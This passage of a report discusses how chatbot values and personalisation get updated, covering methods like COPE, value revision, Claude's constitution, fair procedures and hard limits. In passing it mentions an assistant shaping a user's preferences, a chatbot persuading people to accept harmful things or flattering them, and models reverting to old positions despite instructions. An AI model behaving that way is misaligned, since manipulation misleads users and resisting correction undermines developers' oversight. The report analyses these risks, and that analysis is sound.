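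*COPE* (Cao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for users who seldom give feedback. It represents each user with a learned list of numbers instead of written notes. When a user gives no feedback, the model predicts the score they would have given and learns from that prediction. In tests with 256 simulated users, the base model scored 2.36 out of 10. The trained model scored 4.74 when users gave feedback three quarters of the time, and only slightly less, 4.58, when they gave it a quarter of the time. Cao and colleagues report that the method also worked when preferences shifted. Right after a shift, however, predictions based on a user's old tastes could reward outdated answers until the user gives new feedback.

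Another approach switches styles without storing anything about the user. Shen and colleagues train a small selector that reads the conversation before each response and chooses among the styles the chatbot has already learned. A student who turns out to prefer direct explanations can get them in the next reply. The selector can respond only to preferences that fit the available styles. In the tests, simulated students and language models judged the results.

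An updated memory records what the user wants now, even if the assistant caused that preference. For Alice, the dieter, a perfectly updated memory would record that she no longer wants to be held to her diet, and PAHF would overwrite the earlier note. If the agent kept dated notes and never deleted them, it would at least have a record that she once asked it to refuse.

### Who interprets the text, and who revises it

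In all three methods, people change the wording of the rules and a model applies it. The model learned what "harmful", "respectful" or "concise" means during earlier training, so it can apply a new rule with an outdated understanding of these words. Zhang and colleagues observe that models often return to the same positions despite instructions to change them. They estimated what it would take to shift each of the ten values in two small models. A prompt was enough in 13 of the 20 cases, and step-by-step reasoning was enough in two more. Four needed further training, and one, the weight that a Qwen model gave to tradition, appeared to need changes in pretraining.

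Anthropic responds by explaining the reasons for its rules. A spokesperson told Fortune that models need to understand why the company wants a behaviour to use good judgement in new situations. Reasons narrow the ways a model can interpret a rule. For example, if a rule asks for short answers because users read them on a phone, a model can work out that someone who requests a full contract is an exception. But the same model has to interpret the reasons too, and it could misread them. Developers can test its interpretation on cases that people have already judged, which brings back human judgement in a smaller role.

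Another objection is that a small group sets the values of a chatbot that millions use. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits two lead authors, three other people, "several Claude models" and many further contributors, and thanks external reviewers. Because earlier Claude models contributed, one generation's values could also pass to the next, as GPT-3.5's neutrality did through WildChat.

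Defenders can answer that RLHF never gave the decision to the public either, since companies wrote the guidelines and chose the raters. A published document at least lets critics quote the sentence they object to, which they can't do with a reward model because nobody can read its standards directly. But outsiders still have no vote, and a company that invites feedback can ignore it.

A company could give outsiders more say by using a fair procedure to settle the principles. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, finds this more plausible than looking for a single correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. Two procedures with respectable precedents can give opposite results. Suppose a chatbot has 60 million users in one country and 20 million in each of two others, and that support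 for a rule is 70% in the first country and 40% in the others. The rule passes with 58% if every user has an equal vote, but fails by two to one if every country has one vote.

Procedures can still be useful despite this objection, because people who disagree about a rule may agree on how to settle the disagreement, and can use the same procedure for the next dispute. Großmann accepts that people can build useful systems even when goals are inconsistent, but argues that somebody has to keep making the choices. This also applies to scheduled retraining, where developers choose the raters each time.

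### Limits that should not follow opinion

Some rules are meant to stay the same when people change, though this report has so far treated that as a fault. Azar reports that Anthropic's constitution includes hard constraints, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons. That ban should not lapse because users rated refusals poorly.

The best-policy formula shows why such a limit doesn't belong in the reward. With τ at 0.1, a penalty of one point makes a response about 22,000 times less likely, but user feedback that raises its score by one point cancels the penalty. A hard limit multiplies the response's probability by zero, which no reward can reverse. Real training only approximates this, so a developer who is serious about the limit also needs checks outside the model.

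Stable limits also protect against the system's own influence. If a chatbot gradually persuades people to accept something harmful, they will approve of it in new ratings, but a limit written beforehand will not change.

But people have defended many limits in these terms and later abandoned them. Großmann mentions views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech that were once common. In 1996, most Americans opposed same-sex marriage. If a developer had made that view a permanent rule, it would now conflict with the views of about two thirds of the country.

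One way to separate the cases is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a change of opinion is itself a mistake, H the harm of wrongly dropping the limit and h the harm of wrongly keeping it. Keeping the limit is better on average if

pH > (1 − p)h

If there is only a 5% chance that the new opinion is mistaken, H has to be more than 19 times h. A rule against helping with biological weapons could easily meet that condition, because the harm might be enormous and irreversible, but a rule about tone could not. Many opponents of same-sex marriage in 1996 would also have estimated the harm of change as very high, though, so the calculation doesn't settle whose estimates to use.

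A developer can make limits slow to change without making them permanent. For example, it might drop a rule only when two thirds of people have opposed it in two polls taken three years apart. Under that test, it would have dropped a rule against recognising same-sex marriage by 2025, since support for recognition was above two thirds in both 2022 and 2025. A brief swing in opinion, or a few months of flattery, would not be enough to change a rule. Somebody would still have to set the threshold, decide whom to poll and choose the few limits, such as the ban on biological weapons, that are exempt from the test.
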